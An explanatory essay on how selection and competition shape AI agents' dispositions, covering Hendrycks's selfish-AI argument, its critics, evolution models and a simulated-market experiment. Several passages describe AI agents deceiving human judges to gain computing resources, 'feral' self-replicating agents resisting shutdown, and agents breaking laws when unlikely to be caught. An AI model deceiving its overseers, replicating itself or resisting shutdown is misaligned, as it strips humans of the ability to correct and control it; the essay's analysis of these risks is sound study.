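# Group selection, singletons and the spread of cooperative dispositions among AI agents

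## What it means for a cooperative disposition to spread

An AI agent is a program, today usually a large language model with access to tools, that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. It may book travel, write and run code, or buy and sell for the person who started it. People and firms now run many agents side by side. They make more copies of the ones that do well, switch off the ones that do badly, and imitate what works for their competitors. Over time this changes which kinds of agent are common, much as breeding and survival do for animals.

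An agent's dispositions can change. These are its stable tendencies to act in certain ways, whether they come from its trained weights, prompt, code or goals. Some agents may tend to help others, and some may not. If competition favours the helpful ones, a world full of AI agents could become more cooperative without anyone planning it. If it favours the others, the effects of good initial design might not last. The tools for predicting which will happen come mostly from evolutionary biology, where people since Darwin have puzzled over how self-sacrificing behaviour survives competition.

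Agents already trade with one another on a small scale. In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic gave each of 69 employees an agent and a $100 budget. In a week, the agents wrote listings, haggled and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the humans stepped in only to hand over the goods, as NDTV reported in *Anthropic Ran Strange AI Marketplace With Agents Buying And Selling*. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin, Leibo and colleagues (2025) expect a far larger agent economy to emerge without anyone designing it, closely tied to the human economy and transacting faster than people can oversee.

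A market of that kind might contain two types of trading agent that are equally good at buying and selling. Helpers warn the agents they meet about unreliable sellers, while non-helpers keep that information to themselves. Giving a warning uses some of the helper's computing time and gives up the advantage of knowing something a competitor doesn't, but it saves the other agent more than the helper loses. At the end of each month, the owners run copies of each type in proportion to what it earned. The question is whether helpers will become more common or disappear.

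### Three conditions for selection

What happens in this market is selection: the make-up of a population changes because agents with different heritable traits leave copies, or stay in service, at different rates. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions:

1. Variation: individuals in the population differ in form or behaviour.
2. Unequal propagation: the different types survive and reproduce at different rates.
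3. Heredity: parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations.

The population evolves as long as it has variation, unequal propagation and heredity. In the market, the two types supply the variation, the owners' accounts supply the unequal propagation, and copying supplies the heredity, since a copy of a helper is a helper. Without heredity, the population would stop evolving. If the owners read the accounts but commissioned each month's agents from programmers who knew nothing of the previous batch, the helpers' earnings in March would not affect how many helpers traded in April.

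An agent's fitness, in this setting, is its expected success at leaving copies, staying in service or attracting imitators, relative to other agents. Calling an agent fit does not praise it, and even molecules without minds or cells can differ in fitness. Fitness also depends on the environment, as in an experiment Lewontin described, in which the biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues used an enzyme to copy RNA molecules in a test tube. The ordinary molecule and a mutant both doubled in number every minute. When the experimenters added a chemical that interferes with copying, the ordinary molecule took 4.1 minutes to double and the mutant took 2.0. At those rates, the ordinary molecule doubles ten times in 41 minutes and the mutant twenty and a half times, so starting from equal numbers, the mutant becomes more than a thousand times as common.

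Lewontin stressed that the conditions are easy to meet. Any mechanism of inheritance will do, including culture, so copying a file or imitating a rival's prompt can count. Selection doesn't require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster than the other. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2007) called Lewontin's summary perhaps the most commonly cited one. He also proposed two new formulations, but Lewontin's is enough for a market as simple as this one.

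With real agents, it matters which part of the agent is copied. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), agents traded books on behalf of employees in six offices, and the company then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model affected the outcome of an agent's negotiations more than the instructions did. The experiment tested bargaining, not helpfulness, but it suggests that an owner who copies only a successful agent's instructions may miss much of what made it successful.

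### Why helpers lose ground

None of the three conditions guarantees that what spreads is good for the population. Theorists show this with the donation game, in which helping lowers the helper's fitness by *c* and raises the recipient's by a larger amount, *b*. When two agents meet and each either helps or does not, four payoffs are possible. *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) gives them in general form. The numbers below are for *b* = 3 and *c* = 1.

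| | Partner helps | Partner does not help |
|---|---|---|
| **Helper earns** | *b* − *c* = 2 | −*c* = −1 |
| **Non-helper earns** | *b* = 3 | 0 |

An agent gets 1 more by not helping than by helping, whatever its partner does. Yet two helpers who meet get 2 each, while two non-helpers get nothing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Now let the market be large and well mixed, meaning that every agent is equally likely to meet every other. If a share *x* of the agents are helpers, the average payoffs from a meeting are:

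- helper: 2*x* − (1 − *x*) = 3*x* − 1
- non-helper: 3*x*
- the whole population: 2*x*

The non-helper is ahead by exactly the cost, *c* = 1, at every value of *x*. Even with a benefit of *b* = 300, the helpers would still trail by 1, because both types receive help equally often but only helpers bear the cost of giving it. Biologists use the term free rider for an agent that benefits from others' cooperation without contributing its share.

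Suppose that each agent also earns 10 units a month from ordinary trade, that it has one meeting a month, and that 90 per cent of the agents are helpers. Helpers then earn 11.7 units a month and non-helpers earn 12.7. If the owners copy agents in proportion to their earnings, the helpers' share in the next month is (0.9 × 11.7) ÷ 11.8, or 89.2 per cent. The share keeps falling each month, to just under 80 per cent after ten months and below half after 26. By then, average earnings have fallen from 11.8 to about 11.0 units, and they continue to fall towards 10, which is what each agent earns when nobody helps.

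Every owner made a sensible choice every month, yet the market as a whole got poorer. If ordinary trade brought in 100 units instead of 10, the decline would be much slower but would end in the same place. A small market is slightly worse for helpers than a large one because a helper never receives its own help. With ten agents, the gap between helpers and non-helpers rises from 1 to about 1.33.

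This result depends on the assumption that agents meet at random. If each type met only its own kind, helpers would earn 2 per meeting and non-helpers nothing, so helping would spread. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* concludes from a similar game that the selfish type must win when pairs form at random, and that an altruistic type can spread only if its help goes to other altruists more often than it would by chance. Kinship or choice of partners can create this bias. Group selection, which works through differences in success between groups of agents, also depends on it.

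### Cooperation, altruism and compassion

So far "helping" has covered several different things, and arguments about whether competition breeds kindness often go wrong by sliding from one to another.

Cooperation is the broadest of these terms. It means acting so that others benefit, whether or not the agent gains in the end, though some biologists reserve the word for cases in which both sides gain. Much cooperation does benefit the agent. An animal that joins a herd lowers both its own risk of being eaten and that of the others. A trading agent that describes its goods accurately spares its partners the work of checking, and may win more buyers. Such behaviour spreads for the same reason as any other trait that benefits its bearer, even when the others it helps are members of another species or human customers.

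Altruism in the biological sense is narrower, covering only behaviour that lowers the actor's own fitness and raises that of others. Sterile worker ants are the extreme case, since they leave no offspring and spend their lives caring for the queen's. The definition does not require intent, and the ants presumably have none. The helper in the well-mixed market loses because it is an altruist in this sense.

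Whether an act counts as altruistic can depend on the period over which its effects are measured. An agent that gives up 1 unit today and gets 3 back from its partner next month seems altruistic after the first month, but is 2 units ahead after the second. The usual solution is to count fitness over a whole lifetime. By that measure, a favour that the recipient reliably returns is cooperation that benefits the giver.

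Compassion, by contrast, is a motive. It is concern for another's welfare for its own sake, including the welfare of beings who can give nothing back. Philosophers call this kind of motive an ultimate desire, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* contrasts with an instrumental one. A man who wants his neighbour to recover only because the neighbour owes him money has an instrumental desire, which would end once the debt was paid. His desire would be ultimate if he wanted the recovery for its own sake. Present AI systems may or may not have anything that deserves to be called a desire, but the same distinction applies to them, because an agent can treat another's welfare either as a goal or as a step towards some other goal.

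Altruistic motives and biological altruism can each occur without the other. The philosopher Elliott Sober gives the example of parents. If taking good care of one's children is an evolutionary advantage, parents who really care about their children's welfare will tend to leave more descendants than parents who only pretend to. Their care is not biological altruism, because it increases their own fitness. Conversely, someone may help a stranger purely out of self-interest, because onlookers would be angry at a refusal.

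Helping out of concern for someone can look the same as helping to avoid blame. The psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues tried to tell the two motives apart by having students read notes from a lonely first-year student, "Janet Arnold". They asked some readers to imagine how Janet felt and others to focus objectively on her writing technique, then offered everyone the chance to spend time with her. Some participants believed that nobody would know if they refused, and others believed that both Janet and the experimenter would. The readers who had imagined Janet's feelings offered more time in both conditions, which suggests that fear of blame did not explain their extra help.

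This counts against one selfish explanation but doesn't rule out others, such as wanting to relieve one's own distress at the thought of her. Empathy also does not always outweigh self-interest. In another experiment, the team told participants that helping would mean taking electric shocks that were "clearly painful but not harmful", and even those who reported a good deal of empathy then behaved much as self-interest would predict.

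Owners who copy trading agents by their earnings select for what an agent does and how much it earns, whatever its motives. Suppose one agent warns its partners out of something like concern for them, and another gives the same warnings because it expects repeat business. The two will be copied equally often as long as they behave the same way. Their motives will lead to different behavior only when helping is no longer profitable, or when the one in need has nothing to offer.

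### Many agents or one

The monthly copying in the example requires competing agents. When many agents compete and none can override the rest, the dispositions that become common are those of the agents that leave the most copies or stay in service longest, whether or not anybody would have chosen those dispositions. An agent that dominates all the others keeps the dispositions it had when it won, apart from any changes it later makes or permits, because no competitor can replace it. This is the case in a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its supremacy.

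## Whether natural selection acts on AI agents

The owners in the trading market copied whole agents, and every copy behaved like its original. Real AI agents consist of parts that people copy, change and replace separately. Selection can act on one part without affecting another, so it helps to know how each part varies and who decides which versions are kept.

An agent's behaviour comes mostly from its language model, and the model's behaviour comes from its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Every instance of a model runs on the same weights. New weights appear when a company trains a new model or when users retrain one that a company has published openly. The prompt is the text that sets the model's role and rules. An owner can rewrite a prompt in a minute, and a competitor who sees a good one can use it the same day. The scaffold is the code around the model that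 gives it tools and a memory and controls when it is called again. Companies also vary, and when one company's agents sell well, it grows and its rivals imitate its methods.

People currently make most of the choices that determine which AI agents spread. Companies decide which models to train and release, customers decide which to pay for, and owners decide which prompts to keep. The dispute over natural selection among AI agents is mostly about whether people will keep making these choices and how much the choices affect which dispositions spread.

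### Hendrycks's argument

In 2023, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that competition between companies and between militaries makes AI development Darwinian, and that the agents it favours will tend to be selfish. Two philosophers who reject his conclusion, Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, nevertheless commend him for starting from Lewontin's conditions instead of loose talk about machines evolving. His argument has four premises:

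1. AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, because AI agents will differ and people will keep and copy the features of those that do better.
2. Competition will weaken human control over which agents spread. A company or army that checks every decision its AI makes will be slower than a rival that doesn't, so people will hand over more decisions and check fewer of them.
3. Selection tends to favour selfish behaviour, by which Hendrycks means behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others. The agent need not intend this, any more than a parasite does.
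4. The circumstances in which evolution produces altruism, such as kinship and repaid favours, are unlikely to cover the way advanced AI systems treat humans.

He concludes that the most influential agents will probably deceive people, seek power and have weak moral constraints.

Hendrycks gives an example of how competition can lead to selfish agents. One firm tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent only to avoid getting caught. The second agent has all the first one's options, plus some profitable illegal ones. Even if it rarely breaks the law, it may earn more over time. If other firms copy the more profitable agent, the looser rule spreads, even if no firm wanted lawbreaking agents to become common.

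Hendrycks also expects the process to be fast, because evolution depends on the number of generations, and a generation of software can last minutes. He expects the intentions of the original human designers to matter less and less as AI systems take over the design of their successors.

It is hard to deny that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but this establishes little by itself, since dog breeding and many consumer markets meet them too. The argument depends mostly on the claims that competition will take the choice away from people and that selection without people favours selfishness.

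### Blind selection and breeding

Boudry and Friederich accept that Lewontin's conditions will hold, but object that a process can meet these minimal conditions and have little else in common with evolution in the wild. They borrow Godfrey-Smith's idea of a Darwinian space, which places evolving populations along several dimensions, with textbook cases of natural selection in one region and marginal cases elsewhere. AI development differs from the textbook cases in at least four ways.

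| | Textbook natural selection | AI development today |
|---|---|---|
| **Source of variation** | Mostly small, random mutations | Largely deliberate changes, including complete redesigns |
| **Inheritance** | From one or a few parents | Also from competitors and much older systems |
| **Control of reproduction** | The organisms themselves | The people who train, release and run the systems |
| **Selection** | Blind | Guided by developers, customers and regulators |

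Boudry and Friederich consider the last difference the most important. They think Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. He uses Lewontin's broad sense, which includes breeding, to show that natural selection applies to AI, but he bases his prediction of selfish agents on what happens in the wild, where nobody chooses which organisms reproduce. Hendrycks had set aside the distinction between natural and artificial selection because it makes little theoretical difference in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that the distinction doesn't affect whether selection occurs, but think it is decisive for which traits selection produces.

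Dogs are the main example. For generations, breeders of many kinds of dog have chosen meek and obedient animals and killed aggressive ones or kept them from breeding. This severe competition produced animals that are unusually gentle with people. Biologists usually count a population as domesticated when humans control its reproduction. By that standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates.

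Boudry and Friederich point out that domesticated does not mean safe. People have also bred dogs to fight, and an army that developed AI systems and kept the most lethal ones would be domesticating them in the same sense. But the dog example does show that fierce competition to reproduce need not produce selfish animals, as long as someone chooses which animals breed and prefers other traits.

But a firm under competitive pressure may not be free to choose what it prefers. Boudry and Friederich respond that other risky technologies have become safer despite competition. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety, regulators enforce it and accidents are ruinous. After the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures at the airline, legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became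 safer over the decades, although some early critics predicted that competition would erode its standards.

Customer pressure to fix a defect is strongest when buyers suffer from the defect or hear about it. A plane crash is public, and the victims are the airline's customers. But a trading agent that misleads the other side of a deal may not harm its own customer, who may never find out. Customers then have no reason to switch to a more honest agent, and any pressure towards honesty has to come from regulators or the agents' trading partners.

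Boudry and Friederich discuss a different weakness in the comparison: engineers understand aeroplanes much better than they understand large neural networks. They reply that breeders worked for centuries without knowing what genes were. This ignorance led to mistakes, and new potato varieties sometimes turned out poisonous, but Boudry and Friederich don't think such accidents make the selection blind in the way that favours selfishness.

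Boudry and Friederich accept Hendrycks's conclusion for one case. If AI systems reproduced without human supervision and competed for computing time and money over many generations, selection would favour those that protected themselves and resisted being switched off. They call this "going feral". But they doubt that very intelligent AI systems in charge of their own development would leave it to blind selection, because such systems could plan their improvements.

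### What the models add

The economist Tyler Cowen complained that Hendrycks's argument has no formal model. Two models from 2026 partly address this complaint, and both suggest that selection can go wrong even when someone is directing it.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AI evolution as a tree of possible programs, in which each program designs its successors. Humans don't control the designs, but they do control how much computing power each program's descendants receive, and the model defines this amount as the program's fitness. The most surprising result is that fitness need not rise, since a program that only ever designs worse successors will have a line that gets worse. Long-run success depends on how good a program's descendants are at designing successful descendants of their own.

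Harris then also assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a line of descendants just like itself. Under these assumptions, the population concentrates on the highest fitness it can reach. Whether that is good for people depends on how programs get computing power. Suppose human judges hand it out according to their impression of each program. A program with a true ability of 8 that misleads the judges into adding 3 points scores 11 and beats an honest program with an ability of 10. Selection then favours both ability and deception, although the judges wanted only ability. Harris suggests rewarding performance on a well-defined computing task instead, since there would be no judge to mislead.

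This weakens one of Boudry and Friederich's replies. They argue that an AI system which hides selfish aims must already have them, so deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. They also see no good reason to expect deceptiveness to build up over generations without the designers noticing and selecting against it. But Harris's model requires only that misleading the judges gives a system an advantage, not that the system has selfish aims at the start, and judges are by definition bad at noticing successful deception. The model leaves out communication between AI systems, so it cannot show whether they would cooperate.

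Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, study what happens when agents test many variants of themselves against the wrong standard. In their model, one of two actions succeeds in each generation, the first with probability *p*, and individuals that choose the other action leave no offspring. A lineage in which a share *f* of individuals choose the first action grows fastest when *f* = *p*. Otherwise its expected logarithmic growth falls short of the best possible in each generation by

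*p* log(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*)).

If *p* = 0.7 and a lineage starts at *f* = 0.5, the formula gives a loss of 0.08, so in the long run the lineage grows about 8 per cent less per generation than the best one. If the agents then evaluate their variants against a mistaken target of 0.9, they will move steadily towards 0.9, and their scores will improve all the way. At 0.9 the loss is 0.15, or about 14 per cent less growth per generation, so the lineage is worse off than when it started. Testing more variants only gets it there sooner. Natural selection can eventually correct the error because it acts on real outcomes rather than on the scores, but Lo and Zhao find that this may be slow. In this example guided improvement causes the error and blind selection corrects it, which reverses the roles that Boudry and Friederich give them.

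### Breeders and ecosystems

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two biologists and an AI researcher, addressed the question in *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in April 2026. They distinguish breeder scenarios, in which humans set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment without such control. These correspond closely to Boudry and Friederich's domesticated and feral AI. Müller and colleagues think current research is moving toward AI that evolves in the wild, but they do not claim that this is already happening.

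Boudry answered in an essay, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, and, as he explains in *What Does AI Want?*, condensed it into a comment for PNAS. He and Müller and colleagues disagree partly over how to classify existing systems. Both sides count Tierra as an ecosystem. It is a computer simulation in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, and over many generations parasites appeared, along with parasites of the parasites. The two sides disagree about the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one, has a language model write a new version of it and tests the result. Müller and colleagues see it as a step towards an ecosystem because the agents improve their own ability to write code. Boudry argues that humans are still breeding the agents, because the agents advance by scoring well on coding tests that humans chose.

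Müller and colleagues also doubt that the comparison with domestic animals is reassuring. Breeding cows for the taste of their milk does not help them escape, but AI developers select for cognitive ability, the advantage that allows humans to keep control. Boudry replies that chess programs have been far better than any grandmaster for years and are no harder to control than before. This shows that greater ability need not bring a wish to escape. But a chess program can only choose moves, whereas an agent with a bank account and internet access has many more ways to cause trouble if its dispositions are bad.

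A third disagreement is about what follows when many people do the selecting. Anyone can copy and modify an openly published model, and hobbyists, platforms and criminals all want different things from it. Müller and colleagues think this resembles ecology more than animal husbandry. For example, a developer may select for docility while a downstream platform selects for whatever keeps users engaged. Boudry compares it to the history of dog breeding, in which thousands of breeders made separate decisions and produced very different dogs. He grants that bad actors may breed harmful AI, but blames their intentions rather than blind evolution. He adds that one selfish type is less likely to take over when there are many breeders with different tastes.

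This last point depends on the breeders wanting different things. If most of them want cheap agents, for example, their separate choices will favor low cost, and any trait that goes with low cost will spread whether they want it or not.

In *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry defended their warning mainly on grounds of precaution. They argue that although experts disagree about the danger, if the possible outcomes include the collapse of society, policy should be based on the worst outcome that experts consider possible. They also argue that breeding itself can fail, because testers can only observe how a complex system behaves and may miss rare but catastrophic faults. For example, a fault that occurs once in a million uses has only about a 1 per cent chance of showing up in 10,000 tests. They add that some AI systems can already copy themselves, which would make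 a move to the ecosystem scenario possible.

The appeal to precaution is a reason to act before the evidence is in, but it doesn't show that feral AI is close, and the reply contains no new data on that question. The two sides favour similar policies. According to a release from Hungary's HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller and colleagues want the reproduction of AI systems to stay under complete, centralised human control. Boudry thinks self-replicating agents should probably be banned outright, though he expects some to appear anyway. He compares them to computer viruses, which defenders have kept in check for decades without eliminating them.

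The distinction between breeders and ecosystems will be difficult to enforce unless regulators can tell which one they are looking at. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose assessing the whole system around a model for five properties:

- whether it can create new instances of itself without a human
- whether prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next
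- whether it has ways of producing variation, such as rewriting prompts or merging models
- whether rewards, benchmarks, market performance or evasion put it under selection
- whether it can act on the outside world, for example through browsers, cloud services or robots

An online shop would have most of these if its sales agents rewrote their own prompts, kept the rewrites and received more customers when they sold more, even if no one thought of the shop as an evolving system. Rana and Singh would require developers of high-impact agents to keep records of descent for prompts, memories and model merges, and to meet conditions before release, including a ban on agents deploying themselves unsupervised and tests that they can be shut down. They call for measurable thresholds, but most of their examples are rules that a system either meets or breaks, and they do not give a number for how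 much evolvability is too much.

### Selection in a simulated market

Most of this debate has relied on analogies with animals and older technologies. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (October 2026), Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues tested directly whether market rules can change a population of AI agents. Each run had 20 agents and lasted 25 rounds. In each round, all the agents tried to solve the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). The agents all used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their prompts.

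Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for every answer, right or wrong. In one market, the experimenters fined agents 500 units for each wrong answer. In the other, there were no fines, but agents paid one unit for every token they produced. Tokens are the short pieces of text in which language models write, and companies commonly charge by the token. Agents whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt, and the experimenters removed them. To make each replacement, they picked one of the five most profitable agents at random and had the model rewrite its prompt "with variation".

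The agents had no information about the payment rule or the possibility of bankruptcy, no memory, and no feedback on whether their answers were right. The model that rewrote the prompts had no information about the payment rule either. Strategy therefore could not explain any change in the population.

The rewriting itself might still have caused some of the change. If the model tends to make prompts longer and more careful each time, accuracy could rise without any selection. Pilgrim and colleagues therefore added a neutral condition with no payments, costs or bankruptcies. In each round, they removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of others, also chosen at random. Prompts still varied and passed on their traits, but success did not affect which ones survived. The team ran each condition ten times and averaged the results.

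| | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrong answers fined** | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| **Tokens charged** | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| **Neutral** | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

At first, agents lost about as much in one market as in the other. With fines for mistakes, an agent with 37 per cent accuracy lost 215 units a round on average. With charges for tokens, an agent that produced 309 tokens lost 209. At those rates, either agent would go bankrupt in the fifth round. By the last round, the average agent was making 70 units a round in the market with fines but still losing 60 in the market with token charges, and bankruptcies removed about two agents a round there throughout the run.

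The rise in the neutral condition was not statistically significant, but with only ten runs Pilgrim and colleagues could not rule out that rewriting tends to make prompts more careful. Some of the rise from 37 to 94 per cent may therefore have come from rewriting, though 94 per cent was still significantly higher than the 67 per cent in the neutral condition. The fall to 10 per cent is stronger evidence of selection, because the figure rose in the neutral condition. The family trees of the prompts are also consistent with selection. In eight of the ten runs with token charges, all the agents alive at the end descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral runs.

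Accuracy collapsed in the market with token charges because it is correlated with token use, although nobody had penalised accuracy itself. Correlated traits tend to change together because they share a cause. A model that writes out the steps of a long multiplication uses more tokens and is more often right. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation was 0.82, and it was about as strong in the neutral condition, so selection had not created it. When the market favoured agents that used fewer tokens, it also favoured agents that skipped the working. Some of the surviving prompts told the model that it was "a silent calculator", or that "silence is mandatory".

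For the dispute over breeding, this means a human can set the rule and still get a trait that nobody chose. A real customer would soon notice a calculator that was wrong nine times out of ten and stop paying for it. Pilgrim and colleagues expect more trouble in work that buyers cannot or do not check. The experiment was also deliberately simple, with one model, one kind of task and settings the team had adjusted in a pilot.

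It did not test cooperation, because the agents never communicated or traded and so had no opportunity to help one another. But it suggests one way helping could disappear without anyone selecting against it. Warning others about an unreliable seller takes tokens, so owners who keep only their cheapest agents might gradually lose the ones that give warnings.

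## Cooperation that pays the individual agent

The helpers in the well-mixed market disappeared because they helped everyone they met, including agents that never helped anybody. They would do better if help tended to come back to those who give it. Nowak describes five mechanisms that can bring this about. Two are kinship and competition between groups. The other three, repeated encounters, reputation and fixed networks of neighbours, can spread helping even when groups do not compete.

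### Repeated encounters

Suppose that two trading agents deal with each other repeatedly, and that after each meeting there is a probability *w* of another one. They will then meet 1/(1 − *w*) times on average. Direct reciprocity means helping a partner who may help in return. Its best-known form is tit-for-tat, a strategy that helps at the first meeting and afterwards copies whatever the partner did last time. With *b* = 3, *c* = 1 and *w* = 0.9, a pair has ten meetings on average, and the expected totals are:

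| | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner always helps | Partner never helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat earns** | 20 | 20 | −1 |
| **Always helping earns** | 20 | 20 | −10 |
| **Never helping earns** | 3 | 30 | 0 |

A non-helper can exploit a tit-for-tat player only once. Among tit-for-tat players it earns 3, while they earn 20 with each other, so it cannot spread. In general, a tit-for-tat player earns (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) with another tit-for-tat player, and a non-helper earns *b* with a tit-for-tat player, so non-helpers cannot spread if *w* > *c*/*b*. In this example, the chance of another meeting needs to be just above one in three, so that pairs meet just over one and a half times on average.

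But a population of non-helpers is stable too, because a lone tit-for-tat player loses 1 unit to every partner and gains nothing. At *w* = 0.9, tit-for-tat players need to make up about 6 per cent of a large population before they earn more than non-helpers. At *w* = 0.5, they need to make up half. In a small population, they can pass this threshold by chance. For one set of payoffs, *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* puts the chance that a single tit-for-tat player takes over a population of 100 non-helpers at 0.013, compared with 0.01 for a variant with no advantage or disadvantage.

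Whether AI agents meet the condition depends on the work they do. An agent that orders parts from the same supplier every week has a *w* close to 1, while one that books a single hotel room has a *w* close to 0. The agents also need lasting identities. A program that starts each session with an empty memory can still reciprocate if it can look up its past dealings with a partner's account. But if the partner's owner has since replaced the model or prompt behind that account, the record describes an agent that no longer exists.

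### Axelrod's tournaments

Tit-for-tat became famous through two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised around 1980. He invited academics and computer hobbyists to submit programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each program played every other program, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random. Tit-for-tat, which Anatol Rapoport submitted, won the first tournament against 13 other entries. It won again in a field of 63, although the entrants now knew the earlier result. Axelrod attributed its success to five properties: it was never the first to refuse to cooperate, it retaliated, it forgave, it was not designed to outscore its partner, and it was simple.

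In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) ran the surviving code for the tournament's entries again. They repeated the tournament 25,000 times because some entries made random choices. Tit-for-tat won 63 per cent of the repeats, and a more elaborate variant by Otto Borufsen won 31 per cent, so Axelrod might have announced a different winner if the random choices had come out differently.

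The field also suited tit-for-tat. Many entrants had designed their programs to resemble it or to cooperate with it, and the average program cooperated 75 per cent of the time. When Knight and colleagues added 209 newer strategies, the best of the original entries, Borufsen's, came only sixteenth. Automated training had produced eleven of the top sixteen. These strategies cooperated with other strong players but seemed to exploit weak ones. AI agents that learn by trial and error may well resemble them more than they resemble tit-for-tat.

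### Errors and drift

Tit-for-tat works badly when agents make mistakes. Suppose a software fault stops one agent from helping its partner. The partner refuses at the next meeting, the first agent refuses at the one after that, and they keep taking turns refusing. Each averages 1 unit per meeting instead of 2. A second mistake may restore full cooperation or end it altogether. When Knight and colleagues reversed 1 per cent of moves at random, average cooperation among the original entries fell to 65 per cent, and tit-for-tat finished outside the top ten.

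A more forgiving strategy, generous tit-for-tat, avoids the feud. It always returns help, and it also helps after a refusal with probability 1 − *c*/*b*, which is two-thirds here. An agent that never helps would then receive help at two-thirds of its meetings and earn 2 units on average, the same as each of two agents that always help each other. If the strategy forgave more often, refusing would earn more than helping.

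Nowak considers win-stay, lose-shift even more robust. A player using this strategy repeats its last move if it did well and otherwise switches. After a single mistake, two such players both refuse to help once and then both return to helping. However, against a partner that never helps, a win-stay, lose-shift player keeps switching and so helps half the time.

Cooperation among reciprocators can break down even without mistakes. As long as everyone helps, an agent that always helps earns exactly as much as a tit-for-tat player, so selection does not stop unconditional helpers from becoming common by chance, which biologists call drift. In the example with *w* = 0.9, non-helpers begin to earn more than everyone else once about 63 per cent of the population helps unconditionally. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary cycles of cooperation and defection*, found that a simulated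 population cycles from never helping to tit-for-tat, then to always helping, and back to never helping.

García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, explain that this weakness is not limited to tit-for-tat. Any strategy that forms an equilibrium, however sophisticated, has some harmless variant that can drift into the population and let in another that could not have invaded alone. They therefore expect the amount of cooperation to depend more on which new variants appear, and how often, than on how clever the agents are.

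Among AI agents, unconditional helpers might spread without relying on chance, because keeping and reading records about partners uses tokens. Where everyone helps, an agent that skips this work gives the same help but costs less to run. Owners who copy the most profitable agents would therefore gradually remove the checks that keep non-helpers out.

### Helping agents that seem to care

Tit-for-tat reacts to a partner's last move without considering why the partner made it. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, designed an agent that tries to work out what its partners value. Their Bayesian Reciprocator chooses the action that gives the highest value of

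*U<sub>i</sub>* = *R<sub>i</sub>* + Σ *R<sub>j</sub>* × *B<sub>ij</sub>*,

where *R<sub>i</sub>* is its own payoff, *R<sub>j</sub>* is another player's payoff, and *B<sub>ij</sub>* is its estimate of the probability that this other player is also a Bayesian Reciprocator. It gives strangers a probability of 0.5 and revises the figure as it sees what they do.

With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, helping a stranger is worth −1 + 0.5 × 3 = 0.5, so the agent helps. It stops helping if the probability falls below one-third. An unexplained refusal lowers the probability sharply. A refusal lowers it much less if the partner had reason to distrust the agent, because a Bayesian Reciprocator in the partner's position would also have refused. Because the agent allows for mistakes, one refusal after a long run of help lowers the probability only slightly, while a refusal at the start of a relationship lowers it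 more.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues let small populations evolve in games whose costs, benefits and options changed every time. With a 2.5 per cent error rate, selfish players won when pairs met once or twice, but the Bayesian Reciprocator became the most common type when they met three or more times. With nine meetings, it beat selfish players at error rates up to almost 30 per cent. In the ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperation among the older strategies broke down once errors exceeded 10 per cent. The Bayesian Reciprocator outcompeted all the others at two to three times that rate.

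The cooperative agent faced few rivals in these simulations, most of them simple, and it started with a list of the types it might meet. An agent that helped until the stakes were high enough and then cheated would be a harder test. García and van Veelen's result also gives reason to doubt that any cooperative agent of this kind is permanently safe from invasion.

The Bayesian Reciprocator values other players' payoffs, which sounds close to compassion, but only when it believes those players are like itself. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues therefore call it a "parochial cooperator". Once it recognises that a player helps everyone unconditionally, it gives that player's payoff no weight. This may protect a population from the drift that undermines tit-for-tat, but it does so because the agent stops making sacrifices to help the most generous players.

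### Reputation

Many agents will never meet the same partner twice, but indirect reciprocity can still reward them for helping if others hear about it and treat them accordingly. Let *q* be the probability that an agent knows its partner's reputation, and suppose that helpers help everyone except known non-helpers. A non-helper among them receives help only from those that do not know its reputation, so it earns *b*(1 − *q*) per meeting, while helpers earn *b* − *c* with each other. Helpers can therefore keep non-helpers out if *q* > *c*/*b*, which is one-third in the example. Helpers there earn 2, while a non-helper earns 1.5 if half its partners know its reputation and 2.4 if only a fifth do, in which case non-helpers spread.

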